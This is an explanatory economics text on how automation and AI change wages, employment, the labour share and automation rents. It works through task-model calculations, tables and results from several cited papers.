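A firm that takes the wage as given can gain from automation that lowers its output, because it also saves on pay. If the index rises from 0 to 0.1 while capital, the wage and the skills of the population stay the same, output falls by 1.3 per cent and paid work falls by 8 per cent. The saving in pay is worth about four times the lost output, and the automation costs little at that level.

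In the task model, by contrast, the automation that competitive firms choose always raises output. A firm in that model may also produce less after replacing its workers, but those workers then produce something elsewhere. In Bayraktar's economy, the labour that firms stop paying for is not used elsewhere, so the economy saves nothing when a firm cuts its pay bill.

### Skill mobility and the productivity-led scenario

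Firms in the adverse scenario settle at an automation level of a = 0.526. Bayraktar holds automation at that level and changes only how it affects people's chances of moving between the two skill groups. The low-skilled fraction of the population rises from 50 to 69 per cent in the adverse case, stays at 50 per cent in the neutral case, and falls to 31 per cent in the upward case, as it might if AI helped people learn skilled work.

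The last column of the table shows a separate, productivity-led scenario, in which firms choose a = 0.427.

| | No automation | Adverse | Neutral | Upward | Productivity-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled fraction | 50% | 69% | 50% | 31% | 65% |
| Capital | 2.54 | 2.04 | 2.69 | 2.90 | 4.14 |
| Task services, S | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| Paid human work, H | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
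| Output | 1.40 | 1.09 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2.01 |
| Wage per efficiency unit | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| Wage bill | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Labour share | 64% | 55% | 56% | 57% | 52% |

Across the three mobility cases, the wage is highest where the wage bill is lowest. More skilled people supply more task services, which lowers the price of each unit, but firms pay for many more units. Going from the adverse to the upward case lowers the wage by 9 per cent and raises the wage bill by 74 per cent.

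In the neutral case, output is 7 per cent higher than without automation but the wage bill is 6 per cent lower, which is the combination people worry about. Both fall in the adverse case and rise in the upward case. The labour share is almost the same in all three cases, so most of the difference in the wage bill between them comes from output.

The productivity-led scenario raises the productivity gain at full automation from about 20 to 49 per cent. It also makes low-skilled work less exposed, increases the benefit to high-skilled work and removes most of the obsolescence. The wage rises by 40 per cent and paid work falls by 16 per cent, so the wage bill rises by 18 per cent. The labour share is lower than in the adverse scenario, but the wage bill is 77 per cent higher.

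All of that gain comes from capital accumulation. The capital stock grows by 63 per cent, which by itself raises the wage by about 19 per cent. Had the capital stock not grown, with everything else the same, the wage bill would have been about 1 per cent lower than without automation. Even with the extra capital, a low-skilled worker's pay falls from 0.671 to 0.496.

Bayraktar presents these parameters as scenarios, not estimates. He takes α and the ratio between the two groups' efficiency units from standard values and earnings data, but no study provides values for AI's effect on people's chances of becoming skilled or on the rate at which old capital loses its value. He chose the exposure parameters so that automation would sharply reduce low-skilled paid work. The fall in H is therefore an assumption of the model, and the calculations show its consequences for prices, saving and total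 pay. He also places the current US economy near the boundary between the two scenarios, but this relies on illustrative values for AI's effect on pay.

### A fixed return on capital

In the adverse scenario, the wage increase depends on how households save. They cannot insure against becoming low-skilled, and by a = 0.526 a low-skilled worker earns less than a tenth of what a high-skilled worker earns. They therefore save as a precaution, even when the return on productive capital, after depreciation, falls to 0.1 per cent per period, from 13.8 per cent without automation.

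Bayraktar also works out a simpler benchmark in which investors require a fixed return, r̄. The rental price of capital is then r̄ + δ(a), where δ(a) is depreciation. Setting this equal to the extra output from a unit of capital gives the amount of capital that firms use for each unit of task services:

K/S = [αZ/(r̄ + δ(a))]^(1/(1−α))

Putting this ratio into the wage equation gives

**w = (1−α) Z^(1/(1−α)) [α/(r̄ + δ(a))]^(α/(1−α))**

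The wage no longer depends on S, the quantity of task services. If automation reduces task services by a third, investors withdraw a third of the capital, and each remaining unit of task services has as much capital as before. Scarcity of task services therefore can't raise the wage, which now rises only with productivity and falls only through obsolescence.

Bayraktar sets r̄ at 13.8 per cent, the return without automation. With the adverse scenario's productivity and obsolescence, the formula gives a wage of 0.783 at a = 0.5, compared with 0.895 at a = 0. The wage falls by 13 per cent instead of rising by 17 per cent, and the wage bill falls by about 49 per cent instead of 32 per cent. The capital stock shrinks to 0.92, less than half its level in the full model. In the adverse scenario, therefore, the wage rises as paid work falls only if savers accept a return close to zero.

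Obsolescence causes all of this fall. Without it, the same productivity gain would raise the wage by 15 per cent. When obsolescence is included, the first step of automation raises the wage only if the productivity parameter exceeds 0.45, equivalent to a gain of about 58 per cent at full automation, but the adverse scenario assumes a gain of 20 per cent. In the productivity-led scenario, where obsolescence is slight, the wage bill still rises with a fixed return, but by 7 per cent instead of 18 per cent.

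In the task model, an unlimited supply of capital at a fixed rental price kept the average wage from falling. The fall in the wage here is consistent with that result, because faster depreciation raises the rental price even when investors' required return stays the same.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) has a similar wage equation for the formal sector of a developing economy. Its production function combines capital with a mix of formal labour and AI. Given the return on capital and the price of AI, the formal wage does not depend on how many people have formal jobs. The equation also implies that cheaper AI raises this wage as long as AI and people are imperfect substitutes. Losing formal jobs therefore reduces the number of people who earn the formal wage, without reducing the wage itself.

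### Who earns the difference

Total income from task services is wS, a fraction 1−α of output. People receive wH of this income. The remaining w(S−H) is the automation rent, the income from task services for which firms pay no wages.

At a = 0.526 in the adverse scenario, the rent from automation is 0.100, or 9 per cent of output, before subtracting the cost of automating. That cost is 0.077, which leaves a net rent of 0.023, or 2 per cent of output. Bayraktar assumes that 45 per cent of the net rent reaches domestic households through the assets they own and the rest goes abroad. Because the net rent is so small, raising the domestic share from zero to 60 per cent increases household consumption only from 0.602 to 0.611.

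The rent could be much larger in other cases. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) considers AI suppliers that gain pricing power as automation deepens, and AI-run producers that displace whole firms instead of selling them a service. In its simulation, foreign owners end up with about 70 per cent of the capital stock when the rent stays a constant share of the AI sector's income. Pricing power raises the figure to 82 per cent, and displacing whole firms raises it to between 95 and 99 per cent.

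The rents that automation creates for owners (automation rents) differ from the worker rents that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) study. Worker rents are the part of a worker's pay that exceeds what the worker could earn elsewhere, because of bargaining, licensing rules or an employer's wish to motivate staff. Automation tends to destroy worker rents, since firms save most by automating the jobs that pay them.

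Standard task models, such as the one in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, have no automation rent, because the capital that replaces people earns only its market price. A separate rent can survive only if a barrier, such as a patent, scarce data or steeply rising adoption costs, stops other firms from copying the automation and competing for the gain.

If anyone can buy the machine work without hiring more people, new firms enter and the loss takes the form of a lower wage. Suppose they can buy it at its average cost in the adverse scenario, which is 0.077 divided by the 0.095 units for which nobody receives wages, or about 0.82 per unit. The price of task services is 1.06, so firms add machines until the price falls to 0.82. With equipment fixed, S roughly doubles. If people still do the same amount of paid work, the wage bill falls by another 23 per cent, to 0.46. The economy is then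 the same as the one with added machines, with the wage at its ceiling.

Entry has the opposite effect if the extra task services move with the worker to a new employer, as they might when a person uses an AI assistant. At a = 0.526, a high-skilled worker provides 11 per cent more task services than the firm pays for, and a low-skilled worker 45 per cent more. A rival could offer these workers higher pay and still make a profit. Competition for staff would then turn the rent left after the cost of automating into wages, raising the wage bill from 0.60 to about 0.62.

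Firms can also make losses in this framework. In the productivity-led scenario, the cost of automating exceeds the rent by about 0.046, or 2 per cent of output. In a competitive market, some firms would eventually close unless their costs fell. If workers bore the whole adjustment, the wage bill would be about 13 per cent higher than without automation, instead of 18 per cent higher.

If the wage is fixed, competition can remove the gain to owners without lowering the wage. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that each produce a constant output and choose how many of their workers to replace. This is the case of constant S. The wage does not change, so the loss comes entirely from a reduction in paid work.

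In their illustration, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost pay from other jobs or transfers, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated task saves a firm 70 per cent of the wage but lowers the industry's sales by 35 per cent of the wage. With many firms, almost all the lost sales fall on rivals, so each firm keeps automating until the cost of integrating the next task equals the saving. In total, integration then costs firms half of what they save and lost sales cost them the other half, so profits are no higher than before and workers have less income.

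Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that neither free entry nor flexible wages eliminates this excess automation. But their finding is about how much firms automate, and does not show that the wage would stay as high if displaced workers could compete for the remaining jobs.

### Why people do not take other work

At a = 0.526 in the adverse scenario, firms pay a low-skilled worker for only 19 per cent as much work as they did without automation. Bayraktar's model does not include the search for other tasks, at lower pay, that someone in that position would normally begin. The functions for H fix each group's paid work at a given level of automation, so a lower wage would not create more.

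The loss of total pay depends heavily on whether displaced workers can sell their work elsewhere. For a rough calculation, suppose low-skilled workers could sell all the work they have lost as task services elsewhere, with the same productivity as before, and the capital stock stayed at 2.04. Task services would rise by 64 per cent, and output would be 1.49 instead of 1.09. Displacement would now lower the wage, by 16 per cent to 0.88, but the wage bill would rise from 0.60 to 0.87, only 3 per cent below its level without automation.

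Workers' ability to move in this way depends partly on their skills. Fan (2025) maps 306 US occupations by the cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills they require, and finds that automation and AI affect occupations that need similar skills, so the jobs a displaced worker could most easily take are likely to be under threat too. Fan also estimates that 20 to 50 per cent of a change in labour demand passes through to wages. These findings support Bayraktar's assumption that moving is hard, but not the idea that the wage rate faces no downward pressure.

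The same factors that create worker rents may also keep wages from adjusting. A licensing rule or a union agreement can hold pay in a job above what outsiders would accept. People who lose other work then cannot get the job by offering to do it for less. But workers who end up in jobs without such protection can still bid down pay there.

The difference between lower wages and less paid work is partly a matter of measurement. Bayraktar's model does not specify how many hours people work to supply their efficiency units. A low-skilled worker's pay falls by 78 per cent between a = 0 and a = 0.526. If hours fall in line with paid work, the worker works 81 per cent fewer hours at an 18 per cent higher hourly rate. If the worker still works full-time, hourly pay falls by 78 per cent. A survey would record a rising wage in the first case and a falling wage in the second, although w, H and the wage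 bill are the same in both. Autor and Kausik's theorem defines the wage as total pay divided by hours, so with unchanged hours it would fall by a third in this scenario, even though w rose.

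## Which workers lose, and whether pay or employment falls

Automation raises or lowers everyone's pay together when all workers are alike. When workers differ, those whose tasks are automated can lose, through lower pay or less work, even while the average wage rises. If their wage cannot fall, the total wage bill can shrink even with an unlimited supply of capital.

### The wage of each group

Suppose each group of workers has its own tasks. Let T_g be the fraction of all tasks that group g does, and L_g the labour it supplies. Firms spend the same amount on every task under Cobb-Douglas, so the group's total pay is

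w_g L_g = T_g Y

If L_g is fixed, the group's wage changes by the percentage change in output minus the percentage of its tasks that it loses. Acemoglu and colleagues derive the general version:

**d log w_g = (1/λ)(d log Y − task loss of group g)**

Here λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which equals 1 under Cobb-Douglas. If λ is lower, the same task loss cuts a group's wage by more, because its workers crowd into tasks that firms do not want much more of. Output growth adds the same amount to every group's wage, so wages diverge only because some groups lose more tasks than others.

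In this example, group A does 20 per cent of all tasks, group B does 40 per cent and machines do the rest. Machines then take over another 1 per cent of all tasks, which they do for 30 per cent less than labour cost. All of these tasks were group A's, so it loses a twentieth of its work.

| | Output | Group A's wage | Group B's wage | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capital stock | +0.4% | −4.6% | +0.4% | −1.3% |
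| Fixed rental price of capital | +2.3% | −2.7% | +2.3% | +0.6% |
| Fixed rental price, A takes over a few of B's tasks | +2.3% | −1.1% | +1.4% | +0.6% |
| Fixed rental price, workers move freely | +2.3% | +0.6% | +0.6% | +0.6% |

With a fixed rental price, the average wage must rise, as in the model with one kind of worker, but group A still loses 2.7 per cent. For A to be no worse off, the cost saving c would have to be at least s/T_A − 1, where s is the labour share. In this example that is 2, which means machines would have to save 86 per cent of the cost of labour. If all the displaced tasks came from a group that did only 10 per cent of all tasks, the saving would have to be more than 99 per cent.

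### How the loss spreads

Group A's lower wage encourages firms to give its workers tasks that group B used to do. If A takes over a third of 1 per cent of all tasks from B, A's wage loss shrinks to 1.1 per cent and B's wage gain falls to 1.4 per cent. If workers can move until relative wages return to their original level, both groups gain 0.6 per cent. The average wage change is the same in each case because firms were almost indifferent about who did the tasks that changed hands.

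Acemoglu and colleagues call these knock-on changes ripple effects. Displaced workers compete for work with another group, which then competes with others. These effects are strongest between people who can do each other's jobs, so automating the work of middle-skilled people can lower wages at the bottom of the distribution. If two groups are nearly perfect substitutes, automation that lowers one group's real wage must also lower the other's.

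When capital is plentiful, automation cuts a group's real wage only if the displacement is concentrated on that group, its workers cannot easily take over other people's tasks, and the cost saving is small. In estimates for the United States, a group bears about 45 per cent of a fall in demand for its labour and other groups bear the rest. How strongly groups compete appears to depend mainly on how similar their workers are in age and education.

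### Evidence from 500 groups of US workers

Acemoglu and colleagues divide US workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the US. They compare each group's change in hourly wages and hours worked between 1980 and 2016 with an estimate of the tasks it lost.

No survey counts the tasks workers have lost to automation, so the losses have to be estimated. The first step uses each industry's use of robots, dedicated machinery and specialised software to predict how far automation lowered its labour share. These three measures account for about half of the variation in labour share changes across industries. The second step divides each industry's loss among groups of workers according to who held its routine jobs in 1980. This assumes that automation affected only routine jobs, and that within an industry it displaced all groups from those jobs at the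 same rate. By this estimate, US workers lost 19 per cent of their tasks on average. Workers without a college degree lost 20 to 30 per cent, while those with one lost very few.

A group that lost 10 per cent more of its tasks had 12 per cent lower wages relative to other groups, and worked 8.2 per cent fewer hours per person. In these estimates, Acemoglu and colleagues hold constant the new tasks that each group gained, which they estimate from new job titles. Lost and new tasks together account for 67 per cent of the variation in wage changes between groups. The wage estimate stays between 12 and 17 per cent as they add controls for education, sex, industry trends and labour supply, but the hours estimate varies much more, reaching 26 per cent with some of these controls.

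A comparison between groups can't show whether automation raised or lowered wages overall, because it removes whatever affects all groups equally, including the boost from higher output. In the example, group A's wage falls by 5 per cent relative to B's whether capital is fixed or available at a constant price, so a regression would produce the same estimate in both cases. But the average wage falls by 1.3 per cent in the first case and rises by 0.6 per cent in the second.

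To estimate the level of wages, Acemoglu and colleagues must also assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, a cost saving of about 30 per cent, and capital available at a constant cost. Their model then gives these effects of automation on real wages between 1980 and 2016.

| | Effect on real wage |
|---|---|
| Less than high school | −8.1% |
| High school graduates | −4.3% |
| College graduates | +17.6% |
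| Postgraduates | +22.9% |
| All workers | +4.4% |

Without ripple effects, high school graduates would have lost 10.1 per cent and people with less schooling 16.2 per cent. The differences between groups depend on the data, but the assumptions guarantee a positive average effect.

In the model, automation accounts for 55 per cent of the wage changes between groups but only about 14.5 per cent of the shifts in demand for their labour. Americans became much better educated over the period, which made less-educated workers scarcer and should have raised their relative pay. Demand must therefore have moved against them by far more than their wages suggest.

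### When employment can fall

So far each group has supplied a fixed amount of labour, and its wage has taken the whole loss. To see what happens when employment can change, return to a single kind of worker and a fixed capital stock. The wage is w = sY/L, and a 1 per cent rise in employment raises output by s per cent, so

change in wage = shift in labour demand − (1−s) × change in employment

The shift in demand is the percentage change in the wage that firms would pay for an unchanged amount of labour. Suppose automation lowers that wage by 2 per cent when the labour share is 60 per cent. If the wage is flexible and people keep working as much as before, the wage and the wage bill both fall by 2 per cent.

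If the wage is rigid, perhaps because of a union agreement or a minimum wage, the left-hand side is zero. Employment and the wage bill then both have to fall by 2/0.4, or 5 per cent. Each 1 per cent cut in employment leaves the remaining workers with more capital each, but this makes them only 0.4 per cent more productive, so firms have to cut employment by 5 per cent to offset the original 2 per cent fall.

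Between these two cases, people may choose to work less as pay falls. Suppose they cut their work by n per cent when the wage falls by 1 per cent. This n is the elasticity of labour supply, and the wage then falls by 2/(1 + 0.4n) per cent.

| | Wage | Employment | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible wage, fixed labour supply | −2.0% | no change | −2.0% |
| Flexible wage, n = 0.5 | −1.7% | −0.8% | −2.5% |
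| Flexible wage, n = 2 | −1.1% | −2.2% | −3.3% |
| Rigid wage | no change | −5.0% | −5.0% |

In every row, the wage bill stops falling when the cost saving reaches c = 1/s, because at that point demand for labour does not shift. If the saving is smaller, the wage bill falls more the more employment responds.

A rigid wage also changes what happens to output. Automation itself adds c, but the loss of employment subtracts from it, and the two together give

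d log Y/dI = (c−1)/(1−s)

Output therefore rises only if c is above 1. At a labour share of 60 per cent, machines that save between 63 and 81 per cent of the cost of labour raise output and lower the wage bill. Machines that save less than 63 per cent lower both output and the wage bill. Firms install even these machines because they cost less than labour at the rigid wage.

Even with unlimited capital, employment and the total wage bill can fall if one group's wage is rigid. Suppose the rental price of capital is fixed, group A's wage cannot fall, and A's workers cannot take over group B's tasks. Competition passes the whole cost saving to B, whose wage rises by 0.9 per cent. Output also rises by 0.9 per cent, but A's employment falls by 4.1 per cent. The total wage bill falls by 0.8 per cent, even though the average wage rate rises by 0.6 per cent. In this example, the wage bill falls unless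 machines save at least 49 per cent of the cost of labour.

The US estimates suggest that something like this happened. In a competitive market where the elasticity of substitution between tasks and the elasticity of labour supply are both 0.5, a 10 per cent task loss should lower a group's wage by at most 10 per cent and its hours by at most 5 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that wages fall by around 12.5 per cent and hours by around 14 per cent. They call this mismatch the incidence puzzle and suspect that the assumption of competitive labour markets is wrong.

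### Automating jobs that pay above the competitive wage

When labour markets are not fully competitive, some workers earn a rent, a pay premium that makes their jobs especially profitable to automate. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) shows that automating these jobs can lower the average wage even when capital is available at a constant cost and everyone stays employed.

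Suppose a job pays 135, its worker could produce and earn 100 in another job, and a machine can do the same work for 120. The firm automates and saves 15. The worker moves to the other job and loses 35, so the economy is 20 worse off. In a competitive market the job would have paid 100, so the firm would not have bought the machine.

The result depends on a rigid pay premium. A worker who could accept 119 would keep the job, and both sides would be better off than with the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that premiums do not adjust this way, but acknowledge that the inefficiency disappears if workers and firms can always bargain to an efficient level of employment.

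Let ρ be the proportion by which these premiums make the automated jobs pay more than the group's average. Leaving out ripple effects, a group's average wage under Cobb-Douglas changes by

d log average wage = d log Y − task loss − ρ × task loss

The last term is the loss from moving to worse-paid jobs. Unlike the ordinary displacement effect, it does not spread to other groups, because it gives displaced workers no extra advantage in competing for tasks. Averaging over all groups, with capital at a constant cost, wages fall if

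**c < ρ/(1+ρ)**

To keep the average wage from falling, machines must save at least 23 per cent of the cost of labour if the automated jobs pay 35 per cent more than average, and at least 28 per cent if those jobs pay 50 per cent more.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the premium in two ways, using the same 500 groups. They first compare wages within each group. People in the lowest-paid jobs have no premium to lose, so automation should hurt them less than people higher up. Wages in exposed groups fell most between about the 70th and 95th percentiles of the group's wage distribution. Comparing the average fall with the fall at the 30th percentile gives a premium of 37 per cent. Because high pay can also compensate for unpleasant work, they adjust wages for job quality, as measured in a 1977 survey, which lowers the estimate to 28 per cent.

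The second method tracks which jobs people left. Exposed groups moved out of industries and occupations that paid well for a given kind of worker, where people who lost their jobs took large pay cuts, and where few people quit. The low quit rates suggest that the high pay was a real premium, because people have little reason to stay in a job whose high pay only makes up for bad conditions. These measures give premiums of 19 to 45 per cent, and Acemoglu and Restrepo choose 35 per cent.

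| Assumed premium in automated jobs | Effect of automation on the average US wage, 1980–2016 |
|---|---|
| None | +4.5% |
| 35% | +0.5% |
| 50% | −0.7% |

With the 35 per cent premium, automation lowers the real wages of men without a college degree by 8 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent if only the competitive effects operate. It raises output by 14.4 per cent, but much of the extra output goes into producing the additional machines, and consumption rises by less than half a per cent.

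The effect on the average wage is near zero because two uncertain numbers almost cancel out. Acemoglu and Restrepo take their cost saving of about 30 per cent from studies of industrial robots and apply it to every kind of automation. If software saved noticeably less, the average effect would be negative at the 35 per cent premium as well.

### Automating junior work

Automation can also reduce total pay by discouraging people from acquiring skills. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models careers in which people must do junior work before senior work. In the model, automating junior tasks can make the economy poorer in the long run, even though labour and financial markets have no frictions and machines are available at a constant cost.

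People live for two periods. In the traditional sector they earn 1 in each. In the modern sector they do junior tasks when young and senior tasks when old, and output there is

Y = S^α (J + k)^(1−α)

where S now stands for senior work, J for junior work and k for machines that do junior work. The exponent α is above one half, so experience pays. Machines cost χ per unit of junior work, and firms use them once χ is below 1−α, the junior wage without automation. In the long run the wages per efficiency unit are then

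junior wage = χ

senior wage = α[(1−α)/χ]^((1−α)/α)

With α = 0.6, the junior wage is 0.40 and the senior wage 0.60 before automation. Machines that undercut junior workers by 10 per cent lower the junior wage to 0.36 and raise the senior wage to 0.644, because senior staff have more junior-level work to build on. Total pay over a career rises slightly, from 1.000 to 1.004, but workers earn more of it late in their careers.

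That delay matters because people discount future income. If money earned when young grows by 50 per cent by the second period (about 2 per cent a year over 20 years), the value of a modern career at the outset falls from 0.80 to 0.789. Before automation, someone who supplies 2.1 efficiency units in the modern sector chose that career and earned 2.1 over their life. Now they choose the traditional sector, where they earn 2. The choice makes sense for each worker who makes it, but total pay falls because the economy has fewer experienced workers.

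This is consistent with the earlier result that competition and unlimited capital protect the average wage. That result is about wages for a given set of workers, but here people respond to the change in prices by becoming less productive.

Asriyan and colleagues prove that long-run output falls when the cost saving is small. If the saving is large enough, output rises instead, because the productivity gain outweighs the loss of experience. In the example, with the interest rate unchanged, the modern career regains its original value when machines cost about 39 per cent less than the original junior wage. The mechanism also requires that machines take over junior tasks much more than senior ones, and that people can gain the experience they need only by doing junior work.

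The losses fall on later generations. Workers who are already senior when the machines arrive receive the increased senior wage and were never paid the reduced junior wage. The outcome is therefore efficient, in that no policy could prevent the fall in output without making someone worse off. By contrast, the market outcome is inefficient when automation replaces jobs with pay premiums.

US data on robots fit the mechanism. Asriyan and colleagues find that robots affected junior tasks more than senior ones. In industries where automation was concentrated in junior tasks, employment fell more, the average age of workers rose, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened.

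They also calibrate the model to the US economy of 1980, treating the traditional sector as time spent outside the labour force, so that someone who gives up on a modern career stops doing paid work. For realistic cost savings, robots raise total output, counting the value of what people do outside paid work. But so many people leave the labour force that GDP barely rises.

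## What changes when the elasticity is not one

Under Cobb-Douglas, firms spend the same fraction of their budget on a task however cheap it becomes. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another than Cobb-Douglas assumes, spending shifts towards the tasks that stay expensive, which are usually the ones people still do. The labour share then depends on the amount of capital as well as on which tasks are automated. Plentiful capital can hold the share up while automation continues, but if the capital stock is fixed, automation lowers the wage bill faster than it would under Cobb-Douglas.

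### The task model with any elasticity

Let σ now stand for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Output is

Y = [∫₀¹ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With labour spread evenly over the tasks people do, and capital over the automated ones, it becomes

Y = [I^(1/σ) K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−I)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Firms spend on each task in proportion to its price raised to the power 1−σ, so the labour share is

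**s = (1−I) w^(1−σ) / [I R^(1−σ) + (1−I) w^(1−σ)]**

When σ = 1, every price term equals 1 and the labour share is s = 1−I, the Cobb-Douglas result. If machines do 40 per cent of tasks and labour costs twice as much as capital, the labour share is 68 per cent when σ is 0.5, compared with 60 per cent when σ is 1.

For every value of σ, automating a task lowers the labour share at given prices and raises the average wage if the rental price of capital stays fixed. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* shows the wage result for the CES case.

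When the elasticity σ is not 1, the change in the labour share depends on how much machines save. Suppose machines take over tasks that received 1 per cent of all spending, and the rental price is fixed. If σ is below 1, firms spend less on those tasks once they are cheaper and more on other tasks, including those people do. Under the general formula of Acemoglu and colleagues, the labour share then falls by (R/w)^(1−σ) percentage points. At σ = 0.5, it falls by 0.84 points if machines save 30 per cent of the cost of labour, and by 0.32 points if they save 90 per cent. Under Cobb-Douglas, it falls by 1 point in both cases.

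### Substitution between tasks and between capital and labour

Most empirical studies estimate a different elasticity, the one between total capital and total labour. In the task model, capital per worker is

K/L = [I/(1−I)] × (w/R)^σ

If technical ability limits automation, I does not respond to prices, so the elasticity of substitution between total capital and labour equals the elasticity between tasks. If cost is the limit, a higher wage also leads firms to automate more tasks, so the elasticity between capital and labour is higher than the elasticity between tasks.

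For example, if σ = 0.5 and I = 0.40, a 10 per cent rise in the wage relative to the rental price raises capital per worker by about 5 per cent through substitution between tasks. If firms also automate another 1 per cent of all tasks, that adds 0.01/(0.4 × 0.6), or 4.2 per cent. The capital-labour elasticity is then about 0.92, nearly twice the elasticity between tasks.

The additional substitution is large when firms are nearly indifferent about who or what does many of the tasks. In Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti's model of high-skilled and low-skilled workers, the elasticity between tasks is 1 but the elasticity between the two groups is 1+κ. κ is larger when the productivity difference between the groups varies less across tasks. The additional substitution is why the whole economy in Hubmer and Restrepo's example looks like Cobb-Douglas even though its tasks are complements.

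### The same automation step under two elasticities

The table returns to the economy with ten units of capital per worker and compares Cobb-Douglas with σ = 0.5.

| Automated share of tasks, I | Labour share, σ = 1 | Labour share, σ = 0.5 | Output per worker, σ = 1 | Output per worker, σ = 0.5 | Wage, σ = 1 | Wage, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 60% | 96% | 4.92 | 2.66 | 2.95 | 2.55 |
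| 0.50 | 50% | 91% | 6.32 | 3.64 | 3.16 | 3.31 |
| 0.60 | 40% | 82% | 7.80 | 5.10 | 3.12 | 4.16 |
| 0.70 | 30% | 65% | 9.23 | 7.19 | 2.77 | 4.66 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 38% | 10.41 | 9.62 | 2.08 | 3.70 |
| 0.909 | 9% | 9% | 11.00 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Raising the automated share from 0.40 to 0.50 increases the wage by 7 per cent under Cobb-Douglas and by 30 per cent when σ is 0.5. Labour is the bottleneck when σ is 0.5, so freeing workers from some tasks is worth more. The wage also peaks later, at 4.66 instead of 3.18, and then falls further because it ends at the same level in both economies, where a worker costs as much as a machine.

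The comparison that makes complementary tasks look good for workers starts from a labour share of 96 per cent, which no modern economy has. Statistics record the labour share but not the automated share of tasks, so comparing economies with the same labour share is more useful. In the next table, the labour share is 60 per cent, and machines that cost 30 per cent less than labour take over tasks that accounted for 1 per cent of spending.

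| | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capital: output | +0.4% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| Fixed capital: labour share, percentage points | −1.0 | −1.8 | −2.9 |
| Fixed capital: wage bill | −1.3% | −2.7% | −4.5% |
| Fixed rental price: output | +2.3% | +1.9% | +1.8% |
| Fixed rental price: labour share, percentage points | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Fixed rental price: wage bill | +0.6% | +0.5% | +0.5% |

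The elasticity σ hardly matters for the wage bill if capital is available at a fixed rental price. But if the capital stock is fixed, halving σ doubles the loss in the wage bill, because the price of the remaining tasks falls further when more workers crowd into them.

The percentage change in the wage bill with fixed capital, for each 1 per cent of spending that moves to machines, is

(1/σ)(π − 1/s), where π = [1 − (R/w)^(1−σ)]/(1−σ)

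Here π is Acemoglu and colleagues' measure of cost savings. It approaches c, the log cost ratio, as σ approaches 1, so the threshold 1/s is the same as before. But π can never exceed 1/(1−σ), however cheap machines are, so the wage bill can rise only if the labour share is above 1−σ. At σ = 0.5 and a labour share of 60 per cent, machines must save 97 per cent of the cost of labour for the wage bill to rise, compared with 81 per cent under Cobb-Douglas. At σ = 0.3, the wage bill cannot rise unless the labour share is above 70 per cent.

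A lower elasticity makes the wage fall faster as tasks are automated, but has less effect on how far it falls. From the starting point in the table, firms stop automating when the wage is 13 or 14 per cent lower, whether σ is 1 or 0.5. They reach that point after automating about 9 per cent of tasks when σ is 1 and about 4 per cent when σ is 0.5.

### Why complementary tasks can hold up the labour share

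When σ is below 1, capital accumulation works in labour's favour. The production function gives

s/(1−s) = [(1−I)/I]^(1/σ) × (K/L)^((1−σ)/σ)

Automation lowers the first term on the right and more capital raises the second. Suppose σ is 0.5, machines go from doing 70 per cent of tasks to 82 per cent, and capital per worker quadruples from 10 to 40 units. The labour share then stays at 65 per cent and the wage rises from 4.66 to about 13.5. Under Cobb-Douglas, the labour share would have dropped from 30 to 18 per cent regardless of the change in capital. Better machines have the same effect as more machines, provided they improve at tasks they already do.

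Aghion, Jones and Jones objected to Zeira's model on the grounds that capital's share stayed fairly stable through a long history of automation. They assume that tasks are complementary, which offers an answer to this objection. B. Jones and X. Liu later found that the economy can settle on a steady growth path because automation raises the capital share while better machines lower it.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure the two forces in the United States. They had a language model list the tasks in each sector and judge which ones machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of private business sector tasks in 1950 and took over an average of 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year until 2023. That would leave people with roughly a fifth of all tasks. If the labour share equalled the human share of tasks,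 it would have fallen to about 20 per cent, but it was 58 per cent.

Jones and Tonetti explain the gap by setting σ at 0.3 and inferring how fast machines improved. They conclude that, within tasks, capital's productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than labour's. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 but machines had still improved at that rate, capital's share would have fallen almost to zero, because the output of automated tasks would have become so cheap.

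The calculation relies heavily on the language model's judgements. If the true rate of automation were half the estimate, the lower bound on the productivity gap would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call their draft preliminary. It describes a fixed list of tasks, so new kinds of work count only as new ways of doing old tasks.

Their evidence on computers needs fewer assumptions. Computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent, even though the amount of computing power grew enormously. If tasks are complements, computers' share would fall as they get cheaper. The earlier rise does not fit a fixed set of tasks, but would make sense if firms were finding new uses for computers faster than prices fell.

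### When machines take over the last tasks

Jones and Tonetti call complementary tasks weak links, because the scarcest ones limit total output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices at great speed while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a fraction x of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

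[1/(1−x)]^(σ/(1−σ))

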